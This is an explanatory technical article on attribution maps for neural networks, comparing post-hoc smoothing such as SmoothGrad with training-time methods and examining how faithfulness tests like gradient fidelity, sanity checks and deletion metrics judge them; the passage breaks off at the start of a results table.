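# Smoothing attribution maps after training versus training models to have smoother attributions, and which maps are faithful

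## What attribution maps are and what it means for one to be faithful

An attribution map gives each part of an input, such as a pixel in a photograph or a word in a sentence, a score for how much it mattered to one output of a machine-learning model. For a photograph, the scores usually appear as a heatmap, also called a saliency map. Developers use attribution maps to find out why a model made a mistake, and a clinician may want one to check that a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. US lenders must give applicants they turn down the principal reasons for the decision, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes researchers' proposals to use attribution methods for writing those notices. In all of these uses, a map that is wrong about the model would mislead the people relying on it.

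The simplest attribution map for a neural network is the input gradient, which is the derivative of the output with respect to each input feature. It takes little compute but usually looks like noise. Some researchers reduce the noise in the map without changing the model, while others train the model differently so that the gradient itself is less noisy.

### From class scores to a map

A classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit, and picks the class with the highest. Logits can take any value. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that add up to 1, by exponentiating each logit $S_c$ and dividing by the total:

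$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}}$$

Suppose a linear model has two input features and two classes, A and B, with logits $S_A = 3x_1 + 0.5x_2$ and $S_B = x_1 + x_2$. For the input (1, 2) the logits are 4 and 3, and softmax gives class A a probability of about 0.73. The input gradient of $S_A$ is (3, 0.5), so raising $x_1$ by 0.1 raises the logit by 0.3, and raising $x_2$ by the same amount raises it by 0.05. Because the model is linear, the gradient is the list of weights. It is the same at every input and predicts the effect of any input change on the logit exactly.

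The attributions change if we differentiate class A's *probability* instead of its logit. At the same input, the probability's gradient is about (0.39, −0.10), so the second feature now counts against A, because it raises B's logit faster than A's. Researchers mostly differentiate the logit. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) gives one reason for preferring the logit when generating images to maximise a class score, which is that a probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

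The same paper brought gradient maps to deep image networks. A deep network's logit is a highly non-linear function of the image, but a linear function approximates it close to any one image. The weights of that linear function are the logit's derivatives at that image, and one backward pass computes them all. Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute values of these derivatives and drew the largest across each pixel's three colour channels. The maps carried information about where objects were. Combined with a colour-segmentation step, they gave a top-5 error of 46.4% in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, although the network's training data contained no object positions. The winning entry, which was trained on positions, had an error of 29.9%.

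### Why the gradient jumps

Most image networks are piecewise linear. They are usually built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which pass positive numbers through unchanged and turn negative ones into zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. A ReLU's slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. A network of ReLUs therefore divides the input space into regions according to which units receive positive inputs. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) explains that the network computes a linear function within each region and that its gradient is discontinuous at the boundaries.

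A network with two ReLU units can show the effect. Let $f = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$. At (1.01, 1) the output is 1.02 and the gradient is (2, −1). At (0.99, 1) the output is 1 and the gradient is (0, 1). The output changes by only 0.02, but the first feature goes from most important to irrelevant and the second feature's attribution changes sign. Both maps are correct derivatives of $f$.

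Depth makes this worse. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built networks that map one number to another, with 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, gradients at neighbouring inputs were still related, like successive positions in a random walk. With 24 layers, the plot looked like white noise. They proved that the correlation between gradients at two typical inputs falls as $1/2^L$ with the number of layers $L$. Skip connections, which add a layer's input back to its output, slow the fall to roughly $1/\sqrt{L}$ when the network also rescales its activations. These results are for untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expected training to reduce the effect. They therefore explain where the roughness comes from, but don't show how much of it remains in a trained classifier.

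In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) changed an image too slightly for a person to notice. The trained network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel swung widely. They suggested that the scattered pixels in noisy maps might really be central to the network's decision, or that the fluctuations might be essentially meaningless, and they built their method on the second idea. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) defend the first, arguing that the noise reflects a ReLU network's real reliance on fine detail.

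### Integrated Gradients and completeness

A gradient can also miss a feature. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$, which rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays flat after that. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, even though $x$ is the only feature and produced the whole output.

Their remedy, Integrated Gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$, an input that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the actual input, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies each feature's average by the distance that feature travelled:

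$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, the average slope between 0 and 2 is one half and the distance is 2, so the feature gets a score of 1. For real networks, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations approximate the integral.

The scores always add up to the change in output, $F(x) - F(x')$. This property, called completeness, follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. The terms under the integrals sum to the rate at which the output changes along the line, and integrating that rate gives the total change. For the linear model above, with a baseline of (0, 0), the scores are 3 and 1, which sum to the logit of 4. Completeness thus puts the scores in the same unit as the output. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), it "grounds the meaning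 of the magnitude and sign of attributions".

However, completeness fixes only the total of the scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, work through the function $x_1 x_2$ at the input (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), each feature gets 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first gets 0 and the second gets 1. Each result is correct for its baseline. Completeness also doesn't keep scores stable between nearby inputs. For the two-ReLU function of the previous section and a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives (2.02, −1) at one of the two neighbouring inputs and (0, 1) at the other, and both maps are complete.

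### Two ways to a cleaner map

Post-processing changes how one computes or displays the map. SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, adds random noise to many copies of an image, computes the gradient for each copy and averages the results. The network's weights and predictions don't change.

A training-time method changes the network. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) combined adversarial training, in which the model learns from images altered to mislead it, with a blurring step inside the network, and then used the ordinary gradient as the attribution map. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the Gini index of the attribution scores, which runs from 0 for an even spread to 1 for full concentration, rose from 0.49 to 0.67. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 90.9% to 80.8%, whereas SmoothGrad cannot reduce accuracy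 because it does not change the model.

The two approaches can be combined. Judging by eye, Smilkov and colleagues found that adding noise to the training images made the plain gradient maps look cleaner, and that adding noise both during training and when computing the maps gave the cleanest maps.

### Sparsity, stability, plausibility and faithfulness

"Cleaner" can mean several things, and the easiest way to keep them apart is to ask what one compares the map with.

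Sparsity measures how much a map concentrates its score on a few features. One can compute it without the model or the input, so a map that puts its whole score on one irrelevant pixel is as sparse as possible.

Stability tests compare two maps. Usually the maps come from two nearly identical inputs, and the measure is the largest change in the map across inputs within a small distance of the original. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2024) instead compares maps from two networks trained on datasets that differ in a single example. A method that returned the same map for every input and every network would pass both tests perfectly.

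A map's plausibility is how convincing people find it, or how well it matches regions that annotators have marked. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a persuasive but false explanation. They also argue that human judgement cannot test faithfulness, because people who already knew how the model reached its answer would not need the explanation. That seems right, and it limits what some common evidence can show. When Bhusal and colleagues asked 65 people about their maps, the participants rated the smoothed adversarial ones as more sufficient and trustworthy. Those ratings measure plausibility, as does a score for how often a map's brightest pixel falls on the object, since a model may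 in fact be using the background. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) reports an experiment with planted shortcuts in which training that made maps more plausible did not necessarily make models rely less on the shortcut, and models that behaved better did not necessarily have more plausible maps.

Faithfulness is the comparison with the model itself. If a map is faithful, one can use it to predict what the model will do when the input changes. One common measure, infidelity, applies this idea directly. Draw a random change $I$, subtract it from the input, and take the squared difference between the change in output that the scores $\phi$ predict and the change that occurs:

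$$\mathrm{INFD}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

In a linear model, the gradient has an infidelity of zero. Other measures involve deleting features. Comprehensiveness is the fall in the predicted class's probability after removing the top-ranked features, so a larger fall is better. Sufficiency is the fall after keeping only those features, so a smaller fall is better.

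Shanklin and colleagues show that any two of these three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. For example, suppose a model gives a film review a 0.9 probability of being positive, based on the words "superb", "excellent" and "recommend". The probability is 0.9 with "recommend" and at least one of the other two words, 0.8 with either or both of those words but not "recommend", and 0.5 with "recommend" alone. One explanation picks out "superb" and another picks out "recommend". Keeping only "superb" lowers the probability by 0.1 and keeping only "recommend" lowers it by 0.4, so "superb" scores better on sufficiency. Deleting "superb" leaves the probability unchanged, because "excellent" is still there, while deleting "recommend" lowers it by 0.1, so "recommend" scores better on comprehensiveness.

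Shanklin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a single requirement that doesn't specify which changes to try, what response counts in the explanation's favour, or how to combine the results. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) specifies some of this in its definition, which requires that the scores predict the effects of changes within a stated tolerance and that the changes be of a kind the model's training covered. The second condition addresses an older concern, raised by Sundararajan and colleagues, that a network's score may drop after someone scrambles some pixels simply because the network has never seen such an image.

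Jacovi and Goldberg add that every explanation simplifies, so one should ask how faithful a map is and for which inputs. They also want models that are claimed to be inherently interpretable to pass the same tests as other methods.

### Fidelity to the gradient is a different question

Some papers use "fidelity" or "faithfulness" to mean only how close a processed map stays to the raw gradient. Ye and Farnia, who say so in a footnote, measure the distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps and prove an upper bound on it that is proportional to the amount of noise. Mehrpanah and colleagues likewise measure faithfulness by a gap between the original network's explanation and that of its smoothed substitute. This quantity is gradient fidelity, and it equals faithfulness only if the raw gradient is the right description of the model.

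Whether the raw or the smoothed map is more faithful depends on the size of the change one cares about. At $x = 2$, the raw gradient of $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ is 0. Averaging the gradient over noise with a standard deviation of 1 gives a smoothed score of 0.16, because about 16% of the noisy copies land below 1, where the slope is 1. By gradient fidelity, that score is an error. But setting the feature to zero lowers the output by 1, and the smoothed score predicts a fall of 0.32 while the raw gradient predicts none. For a small step, from 2 to 1.9, the output does not change, so the raw gradient is right and the smoothed score is slightly wrong. Sarpong and Commey also see the real tension as being between describing the function at a point and describing it on average over a neighbourhood.

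The map's purpose also matters. Ye and Farnia suggest that someone debugging one misclassification needs a map close to the raw gradient, while someone using a network to discover patterns in the world needs a map that would stay much the same if the network were retrained on fresh data.

With a training-time method, gradient fidelity is perfect by construction, because the map is the raw gradient. But it is the gradient of the retrained model, which has different weights and makes different mistakes, so the map is no evidence about the original model. A tidier gradient also doesn't prove that the retrained model relies on different features, since a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes to the input. With either approach, when a map looks better, the question is whether the model has changed or only the map.

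## Why smoothing a finished map explains a different function

SmoothGrad averages the gradient of a class's logit over $n$ copies of the input, each with its own Gaussian noise added to every pixel:

$$\hat{M}(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here $f$ is the logit and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Judging by eye, Smilkov and colleagues found that a $\sigma$ of 10% to 20% of the pixel range gave the best maps and that using more than 50 copies made little visible difference. With 50 copies, a map takes about 50 times as much computation as the raw gradient.

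### The average is the exact gradient of a blurred model

Suppose one averaged the network's outputs over the noise instead of its gradients. That would define a new function,

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x+\varepsilon)\big] = \int f(x+\varepsilon)\,q(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon,$$

where $q$ is the probability density of the noise. Mathematicians call this operation convolution with a Gaussian, and it amounts to blurring $f$. The density $q$ does not depend on $x$, and the derivative of a sum is the sum of the derivatives, so one can move the gradient inside the integral:

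$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \int \nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\,q(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\big]$$

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side. A ReLU network has no gradient on the boundaries between its linear regions, but this does not matter, because a noisy copy has zero probability of landing exactly on a boundary and the output does not jump there. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) states that SmoothGrad on $f$ equals the ordinary gradient of a different model, the substitute model $f_\sigma$. *AdaptGrad* (2024) derives the same convolution and points out that $\sigma$ determines the value the average converges to. Taking more copies only brings the estimate closer to that value.

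SmoothGrad blurs the model's output as a function of the pixel values, not the photograph or the heatmap. A linear model has the same gradient everywhere, so SmoothGrad leaves its map unchanged, even if the weights look scattered.

The method does remove rapid change in the gradient as the input moves. The two-ReLU function of the previous section had gradients of (2, −1) and (0, 1) at two neighbouring inputs. With $\sigma = 0.1$, the smoothed gradients there are about (1.06, −0.06) and (0.94, 0.06). Wang and colleagues prove that, for any function whose output always lies between $-F$ and $F$, moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the smoothed map by at most $2Fd/\sigma^2$.

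### Two gradients, each right at its own scale

Let $f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x)$, which is a straight line with a small, fast ripple. Its derivative is $1 + 5\cos(50x)$, so the raw gradient at $x = 0$ is 6. Blurring $f$ with $\sigma = 0.1$ leaves the line unchanged and multiplies the ripple by $e^{-12.5}$, or about 0.000004. The substitute model is almost exactly the line $x$, and the smoothed gradient is about 1.

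| Change in $x$ from 0 | True change in $f$ | Raw gradient predicts | Smoothed gradient predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.058 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.97 | 6 | 1 |

The raw gradient is nearly right for the small step, and the smoothed gradient is nearly right for the large one. When used for the other step, each is off by a factor of about six, with the raw gradient too high and the smoothed one too low. Which changes the map can predict therefore depends on $\sigma$. The smoothed gradient would be 1.2 with $\sigma = 0.05$ and 4.0 with $\sigma = 0.02$.

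Mehrpanah and colleagues describe methods of this kind as low-pass filters, which suppress fast variation and keep slow variation. They object that the substitute is usually implicit, so nobody knows how well it performs, and that models that behave differently can receive the same explanation. This happens in the example, where the plain line $h(x) = x$ also has a smoothed gradient of 1, so both functions get the same map. Someone who cares only about large changes could reply that the two functions hardly differ at that scale.

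For image networks, the substitute function is probably not just a tidier version of the original. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021), in *NoiseGrad*, found that the recommended 10–20% noise is enough to push images across the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes, and significantly lowers classification accuracy. They suspect that SmoothGrad works partly by collecting gradients from the steep region near that boundary, as well as by averaging out small fluctuations.

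Their finding is less surprising given how far the noise moves an image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Adding noise of 0.1 to each, on a scale from 0 to 1, moves the image a distance of about 39 (the square root of the sum of the squared changes). The attacks on classifiers discussed at the end of this section move an image between 0.25 and 3 on the same measure.

### Absolute values and thresholds break the identity

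The derivation works only if the gradients keep their signs. In the ripple example, the derivatives at the noisy copies range from −4 to 6, and they average to 1 because the positive and negative parts of the ripple cancel. Averaging their absolute values instead gives about 3.2, which is neither the slope of $f$ at 0 nor the slope of the blurred function.

With two or more features, averaged absolute values are generally not the gradient of any function. In a gradient, the rate at which the first score changes with $x_2$ must equal the rate at which the second changes with $x_1$. For example, the gradient of $f = x_1x_2$ is $(x_2, x_1)$, where both rates are 1. Where $x_1$ is positive and $x_2$ is negative, the absolute values are $(-x_2, x_1)$, and the rates are −1 and 1.

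Published versions of SmoothGrad differ in when they take the size of the gradient. *BayesGrad* (2018), a method for networks that take graphs as input, defines SmoothGrad with the size of each gradient taken before averaging. Taking absolute values after averaging changes the result less, since it is still the gradient of $f_\sigma$ without its signs. Smilkov and colleagues found that absolute values gave clearer pictures on ImageNet, perhaps because a dark ball on a bright background and a white ball on a dark one produce gradients of opposite sign. For handwritten digits, which are always white, the sign carries information.

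They also describe two other display steps. The first caps the values at the 99th percentile, because a few pixels have far higher gradients than the others and can leave the rest of the map almost black. The second, used by some methods, multiplies the map by the image. This makes the map look sharper, but some of that sharpness may come from the image itself. Also, if black has the value 0, a black ball can never show up in the map.

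Thresholding sets small scores to zero. Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024), in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*, describe sparsification as a common way to get a map concentrated on a few pixels. The discarded scores can add up to a large effect. If 1,000 pixels each have a derivative of 0.01, raising all of them by 0.1 raises a linear output by 1, but a map thresholded at 0.02 predicts no change.

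Sparsified SmoothGrad combines thresholding with Gaussian averaging, which guarantees a robust map, according to *MoreauGrad* (Zhang and Farnia, 2023). However, the map is no longer the gradient of the blurred model. Thresholding each gradient before averaging makes the average converge to something other than that gradient, while thresholding the average assigns zero to pixels that the blurred model does respond to.

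### Other methods and their substitutes

NoiseGrad, the method of Bykov and colleagues, applies the noise to the weights, multiplying each one by a random number with a mean of 1. It computes the gradient of the resulting network at the original image and averages over about ten such networks. By the same argument as before, this average is the exact gradient of the networks' average output. The noise crudely approximates sampling from a Bayesian posterior, the range of networks that the training data would support.

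Bykov and colleagues recommend raising the noise level until accuracy has lost about 5% of its margin over chance. A ten-class classifier with 90% accuracy would fall to 86%. The networks used to make the map are therefore somewhat less accurate than the one it is supposed to explain. A variant called FusionGrad adds noise to both the image and the weights, at half the usual level for each.

MoreauGrad replaces the average with a minimisation. Zhang and Farnia take the gradient of the Moreau envelope of $f$, which is

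$$f^\rho(x) = \min_{z}\; f(z) + \frac{1}{2\rho}\lVert z - x\rVert^2$$

The envelope at $x$ is the minimum over points $z$ of the output $f(z)$ plus a penalty for moving far from $x$. A larger $\rho$ makes the penalty weaker and the envelope smoother. The MoreauGrad paper proves that the gradient of the envelope at $x$ equals the raw gradient of $f$ at the minimising point, as long as $\rho$ is small enough for the penalty to outweigh any downward curvature in $f$. A MoreauGrad map is therefore a gradient of the original network, but at a different input. In the ripple example with $\rho = 0.003$, the minimising point is about −0.014 and the map's value is 4.8, the true slope of $f$ at that point.

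ReLU networks can have sharp downward kinks, which violate the condition on $\rho$. Zhang and Farnia address this by first blurring the function with Gaussian noise, but the map then explains the blurred model instead of the original. Their sparse version adds a penalty that sets every score below a threshold to zero and shrinks the others by the same amount, so it has the same drawback as other thresholded maps.

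Grad-CAM explains only part of the network. It takes the feature maps of a late convolutional layer, which are coarse grids showing where in the image each learned pattern occurs. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that grid, sums the weighted grids, keeps the positive values and enlarges the result to the image's size. Mehrpanah and colleagues count this as substituting a sub-network for the full network. The gradients pass only through the layers above the chosen one, so the map is smooth partly because it skips the layers that read individual pixels. Enlarging the map also relies on the assumption that each grid cell depends mainly on the pixels beneath it.

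Other methods change the rules for computing the gradient. In a ReLU network, ordinary backpropagation passes a signal back through every unit whose input was positive. Guided Backpropagation also discards negative signals. Consider $f = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$. For positive inputs this equals $x_2$, and the gradient is (0, 1). Guided Backpropagation drops the signal through the second unit because its weight is negative, and returns (1, 1). That is the gradient of $x_1 + x_2$, the output of a network without the second unit, so $x_1$ gets full credit even though it has no effect on $f$. Smilkov and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation produced the sharpest maps of the methods they compared but was prone to failure, especially on images with uniform backgrounds.

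Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT pass scores back from layer to layer under a conservation rule, which requires the scores to preserve a specified total. DeepLIFT applies the rule to differences from a reference input. Mehrpanah and colleagues class both methods as modifications of the network's structure. However, the modified model can be close to the original. Sarpong and Commey note that for ReLU networks without bias terms, one common form of LRP gives the same result as multiplying the raw gradient by the input. They conclude in their survey that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and ask researchers to report these with the map.

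### What stays the same

Smoothing a finished map doesn't change the network's weights, so the network keeps all its mistakes even when the map improves a great deal. Bykov and colleagues pasted handwritten digits onto random photographs, trained networks to recognise the digits, and scored how well the top-ranked pixels of each map matched the digit. Raw gradients scored 0.73, SmoothGrad 0.83 and FusionGrad 0.84. The networks were the same for all three methods, so they relied on the background to the same degree.

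Smoothing the map doesn't change a network's reliance on a shortcut either. Suppose a network that reads X-rays uses a hospital's mark in the corner of the image. If its output rises steadily as the mark gets brighter, the mark keeps its score after averaging, just as in a linear model. But if the network responds only to a narrow range of pixel values, averaging over noise can remove that response from the map, as it removed the ripple. The map then looks clean even though the network still depends on the mark.

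Smoothing the map also leaves the network as vulnerable to attack as before, because an attacker can still use the raw gradient. Suppose a system accepts an input when $f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x)$ exceeds 0.05. Starting from $x = 0$, changing $x$ by 0.01 is enough to get the input accepted, although the smoothed gradient implies that it would take a change of 0.05.

Smoothing does make the map itself harder to attack, so a stable map is not evidence of a stable classifier. Wang and colleagues studied image changes that alter the attribution map but not the predicted class. On three image datasets, SmoothGrad resisted these changes better than the raw gradient and Integrated Gradients did on most measures. Averaging over uniform noise instead of Gaussian noise had a similar benefit.

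### When the blurred model is the one in use

Randomized smoothing, a defence against adversarial attacks, is one case where the substitute model is the one deployed, because the defence blurs the classifier on purpose. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) defines a new classifier $g$ that adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, classifies each copy with the original network, and returns the most common class.

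The vote comes with a guarantee. If the winning class has probability $p_A$ under the noise and the runner-up has $p_B$, no change to the image smaller than

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

can alter the prediction of $g$, where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, the radius $R$ is 0.64. More noise permits larger radii but costs accuracy. On unaltered ImageNet photographs, the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues were right 67% of the time at $\sigma = 0.25$, 57% at 0.5 and 44% at 1.

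When a model averages its output over noisy copies of the input, averaging gradients over the same noise is the right way to compute the model's own gradient. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, used this method with 20 noisy copies per step to alter images so that a smoothed network's average logit for a chosen class increased. The images came to resemble that class. With an ordinary network, the same procedure only made the images noisier. The smoothed network had been trained on noisy images, so the result does not show that smoothing alone would have produced the resemblance.

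The match is exact only if the map averages gradients of the same quantity that the system averages. Suppose class A's logit is 1 ahead of class B's on 60% of the noisy copies and 3 behind on the other 40%. A majority vote picks A, but A's average logit is 0.6 lower than B's, so a map of average logits describes a model that would pick B. If the system averages softmax probabilities, the matching map averages the gradients of those probabilities. Averaging the gradients of the votes doesn't work, because each copy's vote is constant except where it jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere.

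Deploying the blurred model also changes the predictions, and makes those of an ordinary network much worse. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) applied the voting procedure to a standard ImageNet network. In the setting reported for attacks of size 0.5, its accuracy on unaltered images was 12%, compared with 70% for a network of the same design trained on noisy images. These figures are for votes rather than average logits, so they don't carry over exactly to the blurred model whose gradient SmoothGrad shows. But they suggest that the blurred version of an ordinary network can be a poor classifier.

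Cohen and colleagues explain that in a space with so many dimensions, Gaussian noise almost never leaves an image close to where it started, so noisy images barely overlap with the clean ones on which the network trained. The usual remedy is to train on noisy images. *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing* (Pal and Sulam, 2023) shows that one cannot expect this to help without further assumptions about the data, and describes distributions for which it does.

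Salman and colleagues instead left the classifier unchanged and put a trained denoiser in front of it, which raised the 12% to 60%. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes a later version whose denoiser is a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. Salman and colleagues stress that the guarantee then covers the denoiser and classifier together, not the old classifier. Computing an accurate map of the deployed system likewise requires differentiating through the denoiser as well as the classifier. Running SmoothGrad on the classifier alone would again explain a model other than the one deployed.

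## How faithfulness is tested and what smoothing costs

Smoothing makes a map less faithful to the original network in some published measurements and more faithful in others. One would expect a loss, because a smoothed map describes a substitute model. The results differ mostly because the tests compare the map with different things and change the input by different amounts.

### Distance from the raw gradient

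The most direct test is gradient fidelity, which treats the raw gradient as the right answer. Ye and Farnia take the expected distance between the smoothed and unsmoothed maps, in the worst case over inputs and training sets, and call it the fidelity error. Their bound on it is

$$\epsilon_{\text{fidelity}} \le \Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt{m}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $m$ is the number of input values and $\Lambda$ depends on the size of the network's weights. The error itself can't keep growing in proportion to the noise, because the weights also limit how large a gradient can be. A bound of this form also needs the gradient to change gradually. Right beside a boundary between two ReLU regions, even a tiny amount of noise moves the map by a fixed amount.

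Their stability error is the largest expected difference that retraining with one training example changed can make to the distance between a network's map and the average map over all possible training sets. For SmoothGrad, the bound on this error is proportional to $\sigma^{-1/(\beta c+1)}$, where $\beta$ measures how sharply the training loss curves as the weights change and $c$ sets the learning rate. If $\beta c = 1$, for example, quadrupling the noise $\sigma$ halves the bound.

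Retraining a network for every changed example would take too much computation, so Ye and Farnia tested a larger change. They trained one ResNet-50, a standard image network, on each of two separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs, and compared the two networks' maps for the same test images. Smoothing with noise of 15% of the pixel range raised the maps' structural similarity (SSIM), a measure of visual likeness that is 1 for identical images, from 0.163 to 0.227. The overlap between the maps' top 500 pixels rose from 0.061 to 0.122, or from about 57 shared pixels to about 109. Most of the top 500 pixels therefore still differed between the two networks after smoothing.

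Smoothing did not always raise SSIM. Between two different architectures, Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T, it left the SSIM of the gradient maps at 0.201 and lowered that of the Integrated Gradients maps from 0.268 to 0.242, although the overlap of top pixels doubled in both cases.

Distances can mislead because they depend on scale. Halving every score in a map leaves the ranking of pixels unchanged but counts as a large fidelity error. Two maps can also move closer together just because averaging has shrunk both of them. The overlap of top pixels doesn't depend on scale. A more basic limitation is that the raw gradient has zero fidelity error by definition, so smoothing can never improve the score on this test.

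### Frequency content

Mehrpanah and colleagues measure how grainy a map is. A map made of isolated bright pixels varies quickly from one pixel to the next, so much of its content lies at high spatial frequencies. They replace the scores with ranks, use a Fourier transform to find the power $S(\omega)$ at each frequency $\omega$, scale the powers to sum to 1, and take the average frequency:

$$\mathrm{EF} = \int \omega\, S(\omega)\, d\omega$$

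They call this the expected frequency. Their "explanation gap" is the squared distance between the gradients of the original and substitute models, summed over the data. The substitute is usually implicit, so they estimate the gap from how much a method changes the expected frequency of the raw gradient. The table gives their averages over 1,000 images, multiplied by 10,000. The small network is a plain convolutional network trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer.

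| | Small ReLU network | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected frequency of the raw gradient | 0.390 | 0.263 | 0.222 |
| Gap for SmoothGrad | 0.104 | 0.017 | 0.001 |
| Gap for Grad-CAM | 0.097 | 0.130 | 0.041 |
| Gap for Guided Backpropagation | 0.090 | 0.031 | 0.000 |
| Gap for Integrated Gradients | 0.007 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Gap for DeepLIFT | 0.005 | 0.009 | 0.003 |

SmoothGrad's gap was 27% of the raw gradient's expected frequency on the small network, about 6% on ResNet-50 and less than 1% on the transformer. By this measure, how much faithfulness smoothing loses depends heavily on the network. Grad-CAM had the largest gap on both ResNet-50 and the transformer.

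A map can have a small gap and still be far from the raw gradient, because the power spectrum contains no information about position. Flipping a map from left to right moves all the credit to the wrong side of the photograph, but the gap is still zero. The gap also counts making maps grainier, as Guided Backpropagation did on ResNet-50, the same as making them smoother.

A grainy map does not always mean that the model's output varies quickly as the input changes. A linear model with scattered weights, for example, has a grainy map without such rapid variation. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a link between graininess in the map and rapid variation in the output, but it covers only the highest frequencies and assumes that neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

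### Randomising the weights

Another way to test a map is to change the network and see whether the map changes too. Adebayo and colleagues introduced two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). One replaces the trained weights with random ones, either throughout the network or one layer at a time. If a method's map hardly changes, it can't help debug what the network has learned. A linear model's gradient map does change with its weights. The other test compares the map with one from a network trained on shuffled labels.

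*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that these tests showed that Guided Backpropagation and a related method, Guided Grad-CAM, do not depend on the model's parameters. Ye and Farnia note that SmoothGrad passed.

Later work questioned the tests. Deciding whether two maps differ requires a measure of similarity, and *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) points out that for some methods the similarity scores distinguished the trained network's maps from the randomised network's, even though the maps looked much the same.

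The result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) describes experiments with pictures of more than one object, such as a shape and a digit, where only one object determines the label. Guided Backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and its maps for the trained network differed visibly from those for a random network. It passed this modified test, as did the raw gradient. This makes sense if the method mostly traces outlines, because its map of a picture with a single object would then trace that object whether or not the network had learned anything.

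Passing the weight-randomization test is weak evidence that a smoothed map is faithful to the original model, because randomizing the weights also changes the substitute model. The test can detect a map that ignores the network, but it can't show whether the map describes the original or the substitute.

A map can also pass the shuffled-label test merely because the network trained on shuffled labels gives the same output for every image. This happened when Gong and colleagues used adversarial training. The network's gradient maps were entirely zero, so they differed greatly from those of the properly trained network.

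### Deleting and inserting pixels

Deletion tests check whether a map ranks the pixels correctly. They replace pixels with a fill value, starting with the highest-ranked, and track the probability of the predicted class. The faster it falls, the better the map. Insertion tests start from an image made of the fill value and add the top-ranked pixels first, so a faster rise is better. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) subtract the deletion score from the insertion score and call the result faithfulness. On a ResNet-50, the raw gradient scored 0.18 and SmoothGrad 0.23. RISE, which masks random parts of the image, scored 0.41 but took 626 seconds for 100 images, compared with 0.78 seconds for the raw gradient.

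Muzellec and colleagues also scored random maps, which shows how high a map can score without any information about the network. Some had a single blurry blob at a random place, and the others had the blob's pixels scattered over the whole image.

| Map | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Insertion minus deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.127 | 0.316 | 0.189 |
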